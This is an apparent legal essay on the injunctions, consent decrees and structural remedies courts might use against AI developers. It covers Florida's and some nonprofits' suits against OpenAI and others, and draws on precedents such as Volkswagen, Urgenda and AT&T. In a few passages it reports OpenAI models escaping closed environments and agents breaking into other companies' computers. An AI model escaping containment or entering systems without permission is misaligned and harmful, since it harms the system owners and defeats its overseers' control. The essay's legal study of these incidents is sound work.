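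If the judge applies that presumption, Florida won't have to prove that a catastrophe is likely. But it will have to show that OpenAI is probably breaking the law and that the order fits the violation. That will be hard for the ban on development. If OpenAI has misled Floridians about ChatGPT's safety, the obvious remedy is an order to stop misleading them, which OpenAI could obey while training any model it wanted. To justify the ban, Florida must rely on its claims of unfair practices, negligence or public nuisance. Those claims require it to connect the training of new models with harm to people in Florida, but the best-documented victims, such as Hugging Face and the Australian health portal, are elsewhere.

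OpenAI will probably call any larger harm speculative. Florida has a better answer than the opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, who had no accident to point to. According to OpenAI, its models escaped from a closed environment in July and from a restricted one in September, so a judge could reasonably expect another escape. But the victims of the known escapes have mostly lost time, money and some confidentiality. The escapes are therefore good evidence for an order about how OpenAI contains its models during training and testing, but weaker evidence for a ban based on the risk of a disaster.

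A court with authority over a company can order it to act in another state, but whether Florida's law can govern how a Californian company trains its models is a separate question. In 2023 the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers raised nearly all of the pigs outside California. By analogy, Florida could perhaps keep untested models off its own market. The ban on development goes further, because it would apply to a model that OpenAI never offered in Florida.

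Florida's best reply is that a sales ban would not protect it from this danger. A model that escapes during training can reach a computer in Miami wherever the training takes place, much as smoke can cross a state line. Courts have long allowed a state to sue over pollution from its neighbour, but they usually require proof that the pollution arrives, and Florida has so far identified little that has reached it.

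The Trump administration opposes a slowdown, and Condon quotes the president as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". State law gives way to federal law, such as a statute or a regulation made under one, but not to a president's opinion. Walker and Lotz describe the federal government as having declined to enact guardrails, which leaves OpenAI with little federal law to invoke against the ban.

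OpenAI could argue that a county judge should not interfere with foreign policy. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a California insurance law because it interfered with presidential agreements with European governments. The week before Florida's motion, Trump had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI and coordinate efforts to keep it safe. The argument looks weak, because requiring an outside check on a developer hardly conflicts with an agreement to make AI safer.

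Federal law matters more to the claim about children's data, because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act bars states from imposing rules inconsistent with it. The Ninth Circuit has held that a state claim survives if it only repeats the federal requirements, and Florida will presumably argue that its claim does that.

**Free speech.** The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle to some of Florida's requests than to others. It doesn't protect false advertising, so it should not prevent an order against misleading claims about safety. It is a serious obstacle to a rule against a chatbot speaking in the first person, because that rule would dictate which words the chatbot may use. Keeping all minors off ChatGPT would also cut them off from much harmless information. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, even though the state had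 tried to cover only the worst games.

A ban on training restricts speech less directly. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. Florida can make the same argument about a model that breaks into computers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit over a boy's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

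An injunction must tell the defendant clearly what it may not do. A ban on developing models without "independent guardrails" leaves open who counts as independent, what the guardrails must prevent, and when development begins. In 2018 the federal appeals court that covers Florida threw out a regulator's order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the standard was too general for a judge to enforce. The state court isn't bound by that decision, but it faces the same problem.

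Florida could fix this by asking for a narrower order. The judge might forbid OpenAI to begin a training run above a stated amount of computing power until a named evaluator had tried to break out of the training environment and reported the result to the court. OpenAI would then know when it was in breach. The order would also fit the evidence better, since both escapes were failures of containment.

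OpenAI also complains that it would be the only company affected. If it had to wait and its rivals didn't, the public might get the same models from a less careful developer a few months later. This is relevant to the public interest, although it would be a poor reason to let a particular company break the law. It is a stronger objection to the broad ban than to an order to contain models properly, which would be just as useful if rivals moved ahead. The warnings from OpenAI's managers don't settle the matter, because someone can sincerely want every company to slow down without wanting to be the only one that does.

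The warnings do help Florida to show deception. If a company warns governments that its technology is dangerous while telling parents that it is safe, the difference between the two statements is evidence, even though a judge may doubt that a chief executive's general remarks about AI prove anything about the next model. But if claimants can quote every warning in court, executives may stop giving them, a concern similar to Ramakrishnan's about safety research.

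### The nonprofits' suit

The four nonprofits sued on 12 November 2026. Public Citizen, a consumer group, announced the case in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The other plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the nonprofits' complaint. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two from SpaceX's AI business.

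The claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, a short statute that covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits allege five unlawful practices:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed people at most intellectual work;
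- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The nonprofits also allege a public nuisance. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want orders that would bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into such systems.

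A practice is "unlawful" under the statute if it breaks another law. Of the five practices, hacking fits most easily, because California already makes it a crime to enter someone's computer without permission. The companies can still reply that the crime requires a person to act knowingly, and that nobody at OpenAI meant its agent to enter Hugging Face. No well-known statute forbids building superintelligence, so the nonprofits would need to prove that it is a public nuisance or persuade the judge that it is "unfair", which some California courts decide by weighing a practice's harm against its usefulness.

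The companies will probably argue that California's legislature has already considered advanced AI and chosen to require disclosure instead of banning anything. Ruling on this kind of argument in 1999, the California Supreme Court held that judges can't use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted, but also that the legislature doesn't permit something merely by failing to ban it. The nonprofits therefore have a good reply to this argument. They have a weaker reply to the rule that lets Californian judges decline a case that would require them to make complicated economic policy. Deciding whether five of the world's largest AI developers may continue their main line of research is close to a textbook example of such a case.

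Attorney General Uthmeier has standing because Florida's law authorizes him to sue. A private claimant under California's statute must have lost money or property because of the practice. Voters added this requirement in 2004 to stop lawyers from suing businesses without an injured client. To sue for public nuisance, a private claimant must have suffered a special injury, different from the public's.

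The nonprofits' most likely route is through a 2023 California Supreme Court decision about a doctors' association. The association had diverted staff from other work to help its members deal with an insurer's policy. The court held that this counted as a loss of money or property, as long as the association had acted to protect its mission and not to prepare a lawsuit. A group that had spent staff time helping parents or schools cope with dangerous chatbots could make a similar argument. A group would find it harder to show that it had spent money because of superintelligence, which nobody has yet deployed.

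Federal courts are much stricter about who may sue. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that spending money to oppose the approval of an abortion drug did not give doctors' groups the right to challenge it in court. The nonprofits are in state court, so neither that rule nor the one that ended the collider case applies to them.

**Speculative harm.** California also has a more forgiving test for orders before trial. Its judges use a full sliding scale between the claimant's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer while waiting, though the claimant must have some chance of winning. Unlike a judge bound by *Winter*, a California judge could at least compare a small chance of catastrophe with the harm delay would cause.

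The nonprofits have tried to show that the chance of catastrophe isn't small by quoting the people who run the companies. They cite Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and a 2025 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he saw about a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". Courts generally let claimants use a defendant's own statements as evidence.

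Amodei's figure is alarming, but it covers the future of AI as a whole, so a judge who considered a single release could still find the harm unlikely. By suing five developers together over all their advanced work, the nonprofits make it easier for the judge to consider the combined risk. But the figure also includes risk from developers who aren't in the case, and it is one man's judgment, which he could explain or revise if he testified.

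The nonprofits' orders would be even harder to obey than Florida's because their terms are vague. Researchers don't agree on what counts as artificial general intelligence, and a new model may be better than the last at chemistry but worse at poetry. A ban on AI systems conducting research "autonomously" would require the court to decide how much of the work a human programmer must do. As with Florida's orders, a limit on computing power would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't stop a company from making a more dangerous model by using the same computers more efficiently.

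The companies' objection to a state court's reach is weaker in San Francisco, because most of the defendants have their headquarters in California. No defendant can complain that it alone was singled out, although developers in other countries and some American rivals could carry on. A separate lawsuit accuses four of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. If a judge ordered the slowdown, each company would be obeying the court and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

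The cost of delay to the companies may prevent an early order. A California court that grants a preliminary injunction normally requires the claimant to post a bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a six-month delay cost each company $200 million, as in the earlier example of a postponed release, the bond for five companies could be $1 billion. Public bodies are exempt, and poor claimants can ask the judge to waive the bond. But the companies might then be unable to recover their losses, which would give the judge another reason to wait for a trial.

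### The orders courts have granted

Judges have been willing to restrain AI companies when the order is narrow. IYO, a wearable technology company, sued OpenAI over its plan to use the name "io" for AI devices. Judge Trina Thompson issued a temporary restraining order in June 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld it in December. In April 2026, she granted a preliminary injunction that bars OpenAI from using any confusingly similar name while the lawsuit continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026).

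OpenAI had given up the name by then. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Delay Trademark Suit After Abandoning ‘Io’ Name* (2026) reports that Thompson refused the company's request to postpone the hearing. She later granted the injunction anyway. Florida can cite this if OpenAI argues that its pause in training makes an order unnecessary.

Cameo, a service that sells personalised videos from celebrities, won a similar order over the name of a feature in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In the *Order Granting Application for Temporary Restraining Order*, the judge found that Cameo was likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without it. Judge Eumi Lee followed it with a preliminary injunction in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI could comply by renaming the feature.

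These cases offer little guidance on how a judge would treat a fear of catastrophe. Since 2020 a federal statute has required judges to presume irreparable harm once a trademark owner shows that it will probably win, unless the defendant proves otherwise. Congress has created no such presumption for people who fear an AI model. The closest equivalent is Florida's presumption for governments enforcing public protections, which is another reason Uthmeier has a better chance of an early order than the nonprofits.

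A simple order can affect a huge number of people. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT outputs as possible evidence in a copyright case, including conversations that users wanted to delete. A district judge upheld the order in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The order interfered with the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but OpenAI knew exactly what it had to do, and the judges didn't have to predict anything about the technology.

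Requests to interfere with a company's main plans have been less successful. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused Elon Musk's request to stop OpenAI's conversion from nonprofit to for-profit control while his lawsuit continued. However, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* describes commentators who thought the judge's reasoning was less favourable to OpenAI than the result.

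Later that month Judge Lee, who went on to grant the Cameo order, refused to stop Anthropic from training its models on song lyrics owned by a group of music publishers. The publishers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm, and they could not say how many songs the order would eventually cover. The two sides had already agreed on what the model could produce, and Lee approved the agreement. Anthropic would keep the filters that stopped its chatbot, Claude, from reciting the publishers' lyrics and apply them to new models.

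German courts have gone further in restricting what a model may produce. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg barred xAI, Musk's AI company, from spreading its chatbot Grok's false claim that taxpayers funded Campact, a campaign group. Two months later a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs and repeated them in response to simple prompts. The court ordered OpenAI to stop and refused its request for six months to comply, though the company could still appeal.

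Anyone can check whether OpenAI is obeying the Munich order by asking ChatGPT for the lyrics. Safety orders about individual users might be almost as easy to check. In an American case from April 2026, a woman asked a court to make OpenAI cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT, which she said he had used to produce dozens of fake psychological reports about her. She also wanted OpenAI to stop him from opening new accounts and to warn her if he tried to use the service (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, 2026).

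An order forbidding a model to help people make biological weapons would be much harder to write. A judge can attach nine songs to a judgment, but publishing a list of the instructions a model must never give would itself be dangerous. The court could seal the list and let a trusted expert test the model against it. Passing would show only that the model refused the requests the expert had thought of, and a determined user might find another way to ask.

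## Specific performance and other orders to act

A company can obey an order to stop using a name by doing nothing. An order to test a model or hire an auditor requires the company to act, and a judge may later have to decide whether it did enough.

Specific performance is the narrowest order to act, because it only makes someone carry out a promise they have made. A judge can issue a mandatory injunction without such a promise, against a company that is breaking or about to break any legal duty. In a consent decree, a defendant settles a lawsuit by agreeing to act, and the judge who approves the agreement can enforce it like any other court order.

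A claimant who wants specific performance must show that damages would be inadequate. After that, most cases depend on whether the promise was definite, whether the claimant has a right to enforce it, and whether a court could tell if the defendant had carried it out. A takeover contract usually meets these conditions. When the meat company Tyson Foods tried to back out of buying a rival, IBP, in 2001, a Delaware judge ordered Tyson to complete the purchase. The contract fixed the price, IBP was a party to it, and anybody could see whether the sale had gone through.

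### Running a business or achieving a result

English courts have long refused to order a company to keep a business running. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, explained why in *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd* (1997), reported in Estates Gazette. Argyll ran a Safeway supermarket, the largest of about 25 shops in a Sheffield shopping centre. Its lease, which lasted until 2014, required it to keep the premises open for retail trade. The shop lost about £70,000 in a year, so Argyll closed it in May 1995 and stripped out the fittings. The landlord sued for an order that Argyll reopen it.

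The trial judge refused to order Argyll to trade, partly because refitting the shop would cost more than £1 million. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to trade for the rest of the lease. That order never took effect because another company took over the lease, but the House of Lords still reversed it.

Lord Hoffmann distinguished between an order to carry on an activity and an order to achieve a result. A court can inspect a finished house once, but if it orders a company to run a supermarket, the two sides can keep returning to argue about whether the company is running it properly. The lease didn't specify how much Argyll had to sell or how much of the floor it had to use, so a reluctant tenant could have cut costs as far as the wording allowed. The court could enforce its order only by punishing Argyll for contempt, and Hoffmann thought that working under such a threat was "no way to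 run a business".

He also shared Judge Bergan's worry, in the cement plant case, about the bargaining power that an order gives the claimant. If reopening would cost Argyll more than the closure cost the landlord, the landlord could demand a large sum to release Argyll from the order.

In a 2000 case that also involved Safeway, Scottish judges declined to follow the Lords and held that a promise to keep a shop open was enforceable, according to Building Law Monthly's *Keep Open Covenant Held to Be Enforceable in Scotland*. Scottish law entitles a claimant to performance by default, while English law treats it as exceptional.

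### An order to run a safety programme

Suppose an AI developer promised a business partner that it would "maintain a robust safety programme", then dismissed most of its safety staff. The partner asks a court to enforce the promise. The wording doesn't specify how many people the developer must employ, which dangers they must test for, or what test result should stop a release. The developer could keep three researchers and argue that it had complied. Hoffmann's objections to the supermarket order apply almost word for word.

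Some of his other reasons are much weaker for AI. He thought it wasteful to make a company trade at a loss when money could compensate the landlord. But in the earlier example of a possible $10 trillion catastrophe, a $50 million precaution reduced the expected harm by $500 million. Performance there costs far less than the harm it prevents, and damages would be no substitute. That is a good reason to want an order, but "robust" is still hard to define. Hoffmann also pointed out that English courts might refuse to order someone to run a business even where damages were inadequate.

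A better contract would divide the programme into specific results. For example, the developer could promise to give a named evaluator 30 days with each new model before release, have the evaluator try to make the model escape from a closed network, and send the partner the full report. A judge could check each step from a few documents. However, completing all of them wouldn't prove that the model was safe, since the evaluator might not think of the right test. The court would be enforcing only the examination, so somebody would still have to decide what to do about a bad report.

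Determined courts can supervise open-ended work. American judges have overseen the reform of schools and prisons for decades, often with a monitor's help. But those cases usually involved proven violations of constitutional rights, and a judge would need a strong reason to take on similar work for a breach of a business contract.

### Promises without an enforcer

The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and the precautions they will take if a model becomes capable enough. Some of the commitments are fairly definite, but a framework is normally a statement of company policy, which the company can revise. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

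Even a promise of a specific amount can be unenforceable. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the research team had never received anything close to that amount, and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. A court could have compared the computing power promised with the amount delivered, but OpenAI had made the promise to the public, so nobody had an obvious right to sue over it.

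People can sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if they reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. A researcher who had left a well-paid job to join the team might have had an argument, though a court would more likely have awarded money than ordered OpenAI to hand over the computers. Most people whom a dangerous model might hurt have never read or relied on a safety framework.

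The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the same weakness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models during training and use, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor who assesses them independently, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

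The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last column below shows what a court could check if someone had the right to sue.

| Commitment | Deadline | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether a team exists, but not whether it is any good |
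| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company has signed a contract with one |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | Whether the company has announced them |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Whether standards exist, but not whether they are high enough |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 | Very little, because the company promised only to aim for it |

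The second commitment is the easiest to enforce, but a company could fulfil it by hiring an auditor on 31 December and giving the auditor no work until summer. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord is not a contract in the usual sense, which requires each side to give or promise something in exchange. Reports mention nothing that the government promised in return. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and describes it as formalising self-regulation. The government would be the obvious party to enforce the companies' promises, but Trump has told the companies to police themselves.

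Even if the accord were a contract, members of the public probably couldn't enforce it. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let a California county sue drug companies for breaking price agreements with the federal government, although those agreements helped clinics like the county's. The government could avoid the problem by writing the commitments into its contracts when it buys AI services. It and any large customer that insisted on the same terms would then be entitled to performance, but either could waive the commitments in exchange for a discount. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its restructuring are more promising, because those officials are responsible to the public and can go to court.

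A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the state's attorney general enforce that duty by seeking a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer that would lose $200 million by delaying a release for six months, as in the earlier example, might choose to pay the penalty instead. The attorney general might do better by also seeking an injunction under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws.

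### Can deception law fill the gap?

An official can use deception law against a company that breaks a public promise, even if the official was not a party to that promise. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, and states have nearly identical powers. After seven AI companies made an earlier set of voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a commentary from the law firm Kelley Drye, argued that the FTC could enforce them this way. The agency had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

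Furchtgott-Roth and Arner disagree in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, arguing that a judge might well ask how the FTC could enforce a voluntary agreement that it had not signed and whose subject it had no authority to regulate. That objection would defeat a claim for breach of contract, but a deception claim rests on what the company told consumers. If a company announced that an outside auditor was checking its models when it had hired nobody, the FTC wouldn't need the agreement to prove that the announcement was false.

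Vaguer promises are harder for the FTC to use, because it would have to show that a reasonable consumer would understand the commitment in a particular way and that the commitment was likely to affect the consumer's choices. Someone might choose a chatbot because the company promised to protect children, but few people choose one because a committee of the company's directors receives audit reports.

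A court that finds deception can order the company to stop making the false claim, but the company can obey by withdrawing the promise. For example, a developer that falsely advertised that it had an auditor could take down the advertisement without hiring one. Deception law therefore has the perverse side effect of encouraging cautious lawyers to advise companies to promise less.

The FTC has obtained more in settlements, which require the company's agreement. Many of them oblige the company to run a privacy programme for 20 years and have outsiders assess it. The FTC was the regulator that lost to the medical laboratory when it tried to impose a "reasonable" data security programme. Kelley Drye concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlement, so courts have rarely had to decide how much the agency could order against a company's will.

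The FTC has shown interest in the subject. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, reported an investigation the day after the companies signed the accord, and in October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. But deception law could also discourage some precautions. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* describes an FTC proposal under which changing a model's answers to avoid liability under certain state laws could raise concerns about deception. A developer might then face a federal complaint for a change it made to satisfy state law. Disclosing the change to users should reduce that risk, since the FTC's theory concerns undisclosed aims.

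### Volkswagen: a target with a price

Companies have carried out very large orders to act when the orders specified a number. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. In October 2016 a federal judge in San Francisco approved a consent decree covering the roughly 475,000 affected cars in the United States with two-litre engines. Owners could sell their cars back for their pre-scandal value plus at least $5,100, or wait for a repair if regulators approved one. A second decree covered about 80,000 cars with larger engines.

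The first decree required Volkswagen to remove or repair 85 per cent of the two-litre cars by 30 June 2019. For each percentage point below that, it would owe $85 million to a trust that paid for cleaner vehicles and engines, with a further payment for falling short in California. One percentage point was about 4,750 cars, so each missing car would cost the company nearly $18,000. By early 2018 it had spent about $7.4 billion buying back about 350,000 diesel cars, or around $21,000 each. Missing the target would therefore have saved it little. It also could not choose to pay the penalty instead, because it had to buy any eligible car that an owner offered. It had removed or repaired nearly 83 per cent of the cars by early 2018 and passed 85 per cent before the deadline.

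Ordinary consumer settlements do far worse, with a typical claims rate of 9 per cent. The size of the payment explains part of the difference, since a car owner who stood to receive $20,000 had a much better reason to reply than someone owed $20. But the target also gave Volkswagen a reason to raise participation, because the company would have had to pay for the cars it missed.

The same decree shows the risk of choosing the wrong target. It required Volkswagen to spend $2 billion over ten years promoting electric vehicles, and the company created a network of chargers called Electrify America. Drivers complained for years about chargers that didn't work. A target for working chargers would have been closer to what drivers needed than a spending target.

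A court could similarly require a developer whose AI agents broke into other companies' computers to find and close 95 per cent of the intrusions by a certain date and pay a fixed sum for each one left open. This target would be harder to apply than Volkswagen's, which was based on a known number of cars sold, because nobody knows how many systems OpenAI's agents entered. A developer would also reach 95 per cent more easily by searching less thoroughly. The order would work better if it required the developer to search a specified set of logs and gave it, say, ten days to notify every party it identified.

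### Meta: default limits for teenagers

A settlement can also change how a product works. In October 2023 a group of states sued Meta, accusing it of misleading the public about the dangers Facebook and Instagram pose to young people and of collecting data from children under 13. Meta denied breaking the law. After more than two years of negotiations and the start of the trial, Meta and 29 states filed a *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) on 26 August.

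The agreement would set daily time limits and night-time blocks as the default for teenagers. Meta would also have to check ages more thoroughly to keep children off its platforms and teenagers away from age-restricted material, give parents more tools, and pay the states. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* asked the judge to find the terms fair, reasonable and consistent with the law. She didn't have to decide what she would have ordered after a trial. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that a consent decree may go further than a court could have gone on its own. This matters for products that carry speech, because a company that settles can choose not to raise First Amendment objections. Florida's attempt to restrict how ChatGPT talks to minors faces serious objections of this kind.

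An investigator could check the night-time block by opening an account with a teenager's date of birth and trying to use it during the blocked hours. Making the block a default does not specify who may switch it off, and that would largely determine how many teenagers it affects. It is harder to judge whether a company has improved its age checks without a maximum error rate. A settlement with a chatbot company could set one, for example by requiring that no more than 5 per cent of test accounts opened by children under 13 get through.

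### Urgenda and Shell: where the number comes from

Volkswagen and Meta agreed to their terms. In the Netherlands, judges have imposed numerical targets on defendants who fought them, with mixed results.

Urgenda, an environmental group, sued the Dutch state for doing too little about climate change. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the state to reduce national greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019, relying on the state's duty to protect its residents' lives and well-being. The order let the government choose how to cut emissions, so judges didn't have to run the country's energy policy.

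The government closed a coal power station early, and emissions in 2020 were just over 25 per cent below the 1990 level. A mild winter and the pandemic, which reduced traffic, also helped, and emissions rose again in 2021, so the order deserves only some of the credit. But everybody could see how close the state was to the target, and missing it would have been an obvious breach. Dutch courts have continued to rule this way. In January 2026 Greenpeace won a case on behalf of residents of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and in November an appeal court refused to suspend the state's duty to draft binding national targets (Gore-Langton 2026, *Appeal court rejects state bid to pause Bonaire climate ruling*).

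The environmental group Milieudefensie then sought an order against a company like the one Urgenda had won against the state. In May 2021 the same court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent from their 2019 level by 2030. The order also covered emissions from the fuel that Shell's customers burned (*Shell Returns to Dutch Supreme Court in Landmark Climate Case*, 2026), though for those the court required only Shell's best efforts.

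An appeal court reversed the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found no scientific agreement on the percentage by which a particular oil company must cut them. It also thought that other companies could sell the fuel if Shell sold less. The judges saw no threatened breach over emissions from Shell's own operations, because the company already planned to cut them enough. The reversal came six years before the deadline, so nobody found out whether Shell would have met the target.

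Shell calls the ruling a complete rejection of Milieudefensie's claims, while Milieudefensie (2026) says it confirmed Shell's duty to reduce emissions. Both are right, and the problem with a duty that specifies no amount is that it allows both readings. Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. Shell argued there that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits for a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). *Big Oil on Trial* (Donovan, 2026) reported that the case was still pending in mid-October.

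Milieudefensie has meanwhile started a second case, which tests whether the bare duty has any practical effect. According to Drimble's *Milieudefensie komt met dagvaarding in tweede zaak tegen Shell*, the group argues that Shell's plans to extract and sell more fossil fuel conflict with the 2024 ruling, and says that Shell has an interest in 700 undeveloped oil and gas fields. A judge who accepted this argument could forbid Shell to open new fields. Compliance with that order would be much easier to check than whether Shell has made a fair contribution to slowing climate change.

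The Shell order set a precise number, which made compliance easy to check, but it was still overturned. The Urgenda target survived because the Dutch state found it hard to reject the source of the number. Climate scientists had concluded in 2007 that rich countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. The state had accepted that range in international negotiations and had once planned a 30 per cent cut itself. The judges chose the bottom of the range. Shell, by contrast, had never accepted its 45 per cent target, and no law or scientific consensus assigned that figure to the company.

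French claimants who sued TotalEnergies could rely on a 2017 law that requires large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious environmental harm. Under that law, a judge can examine the plan without having to invent a duty. In June 2026 a Paris court ordered the company to account for its customers' emissions (Euronews, *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions*, 2026). California's requirement that AI developers publish and follow a safety framework could give its courts a similar starting point.

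A judge who wanted to order an AI developer to halve the risk of catastrophe would have a harder task than the judges in the Shell case, because scientists can measure carbon dioxide, but nobody can yet measure the risk from a model well enough to say when it has halved. The order would have to set a figure for something a court can count, such as days of outside testing or escape routes left open, and the developer could object that the judge had made the figure up.

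The minimum internal standards that the accord's signatories promised for 31 January 2027 could answer that objection. If a company's standards require outsiders to test every new model for 30 days, a court that later finds the company negligent can hold it to that figure. The company's lawyers may therefore advise it to leave the figure out.

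## Structural remedies that change who owns or controls a company

A company that has to meet a figure set by a court still has an incentive to do so as cheaply as it can, so somebody has to keep checking. A structural remedy tries to remove that incentive. Under a divestiture order, the company sells or spins off part of itself. A court or legislature can also require two lines of business to be run by separate companies. A change of governance keeps the business whole but changes who appoints the directors, whose interests they must consider, or who can overrule them.

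The American telephone system shows why changing a company's ownership can work better than imposing a rule. Until 1984 AT&T owned most of the country's local phone lines and also sold long-distance calls. MCI, a long-distance rival, could reach its customers only through those local lines, so AT&T gained whenever MCI's connections were worse than its own. Regulators could order AT&T to treat MCI equally, but AT&T's engineers understood the network far better than any regulator did and had new opportunities every day to hinder MCI. Once separate companies owned the local lines and could not sell long-distance calls themselves, they gained nothing by favouring AT&T.

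### Standard Oil and the Bell System

In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, which had once refined about 90 per cent of American oil. The parent company distributed its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of the parent, now owned about a quarter of each of the 34 separate companies. Shareholders like him had little to gain from a price war among their own companies, and for years most of the companies kept to their old territories. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 65 per cent before the ruling, as other producers opened new fields in Texas and elsewhere.

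AT&T and its local companies, known as the Bell System, agreed to a break-up in 1982 to settle a government lawsuit. On 1 January 1984, seven regional companies took over the local networks, while AT&T kept long distance, its equipment factories and its research laboratories. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent to less than half by the late 1990s, and prices fell steeply. The break-up separated the businesses whose combination had created a conflict of interest, whereas the Standard Oil order initially left the same people profiting from every successor company. But the new structure didn't last. The regional companies merged with one another, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T and took its name.

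Robert Crandall, an economist at the Brookings Institution, reviewed the major break-ups in *The Failure of Structural Relief in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases* (2001) and found very little evidence that they had increased competition, raised output or lowered prices. The Bell System was the exception, but he thought the government could have achieved the same benefits more cheaply. He credited the competition to a rule in the settlement that required local telephone companies to give every long-distance carrier equally good connections. Canada later opened its long-distance market with a similar rule and no break-up.

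Crandall's review gives good reason to doubt that break-ups lower prices, but it is weaker evidence of what would have happened without them, since nobody can observe an undivided Standard Oil in 1920. Several of the cases also ended so late that the market had already changed. The Canadian comparison is his best evidence, although Canadian regulators could watch the American experiment for eight years before writing their own rule.

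### Microsoft and Google

No American court has broken up a large technology company since AT&T. The one judge who tried, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ordered Microsoft in June 2000 to split into one company that sold the Windows operating system and another that sold everything else, on the theory that an independent software company would be willing to write programs for Windows' rivals. A year later the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but threw out the break-up because Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy, had not properly explained it, and had secretly talked to reporters about the case. The appeals judges added that Microsoft had grown as a single company, so there was no obvious way to divide it. They also wanted a clearer causal connection between its illegal conduct and its monopoly. The government dropped the break-up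 and settled for rules about Microsoft's behaviour.

That ruling shaped the case over Google's search engine. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had kept its monopoly illegally, through contracts that in practice made it the only search engine that came with phones and browsers. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, which accounts for 20 per cent of American searches. It also wanted an order requiring Google to sell the Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years.

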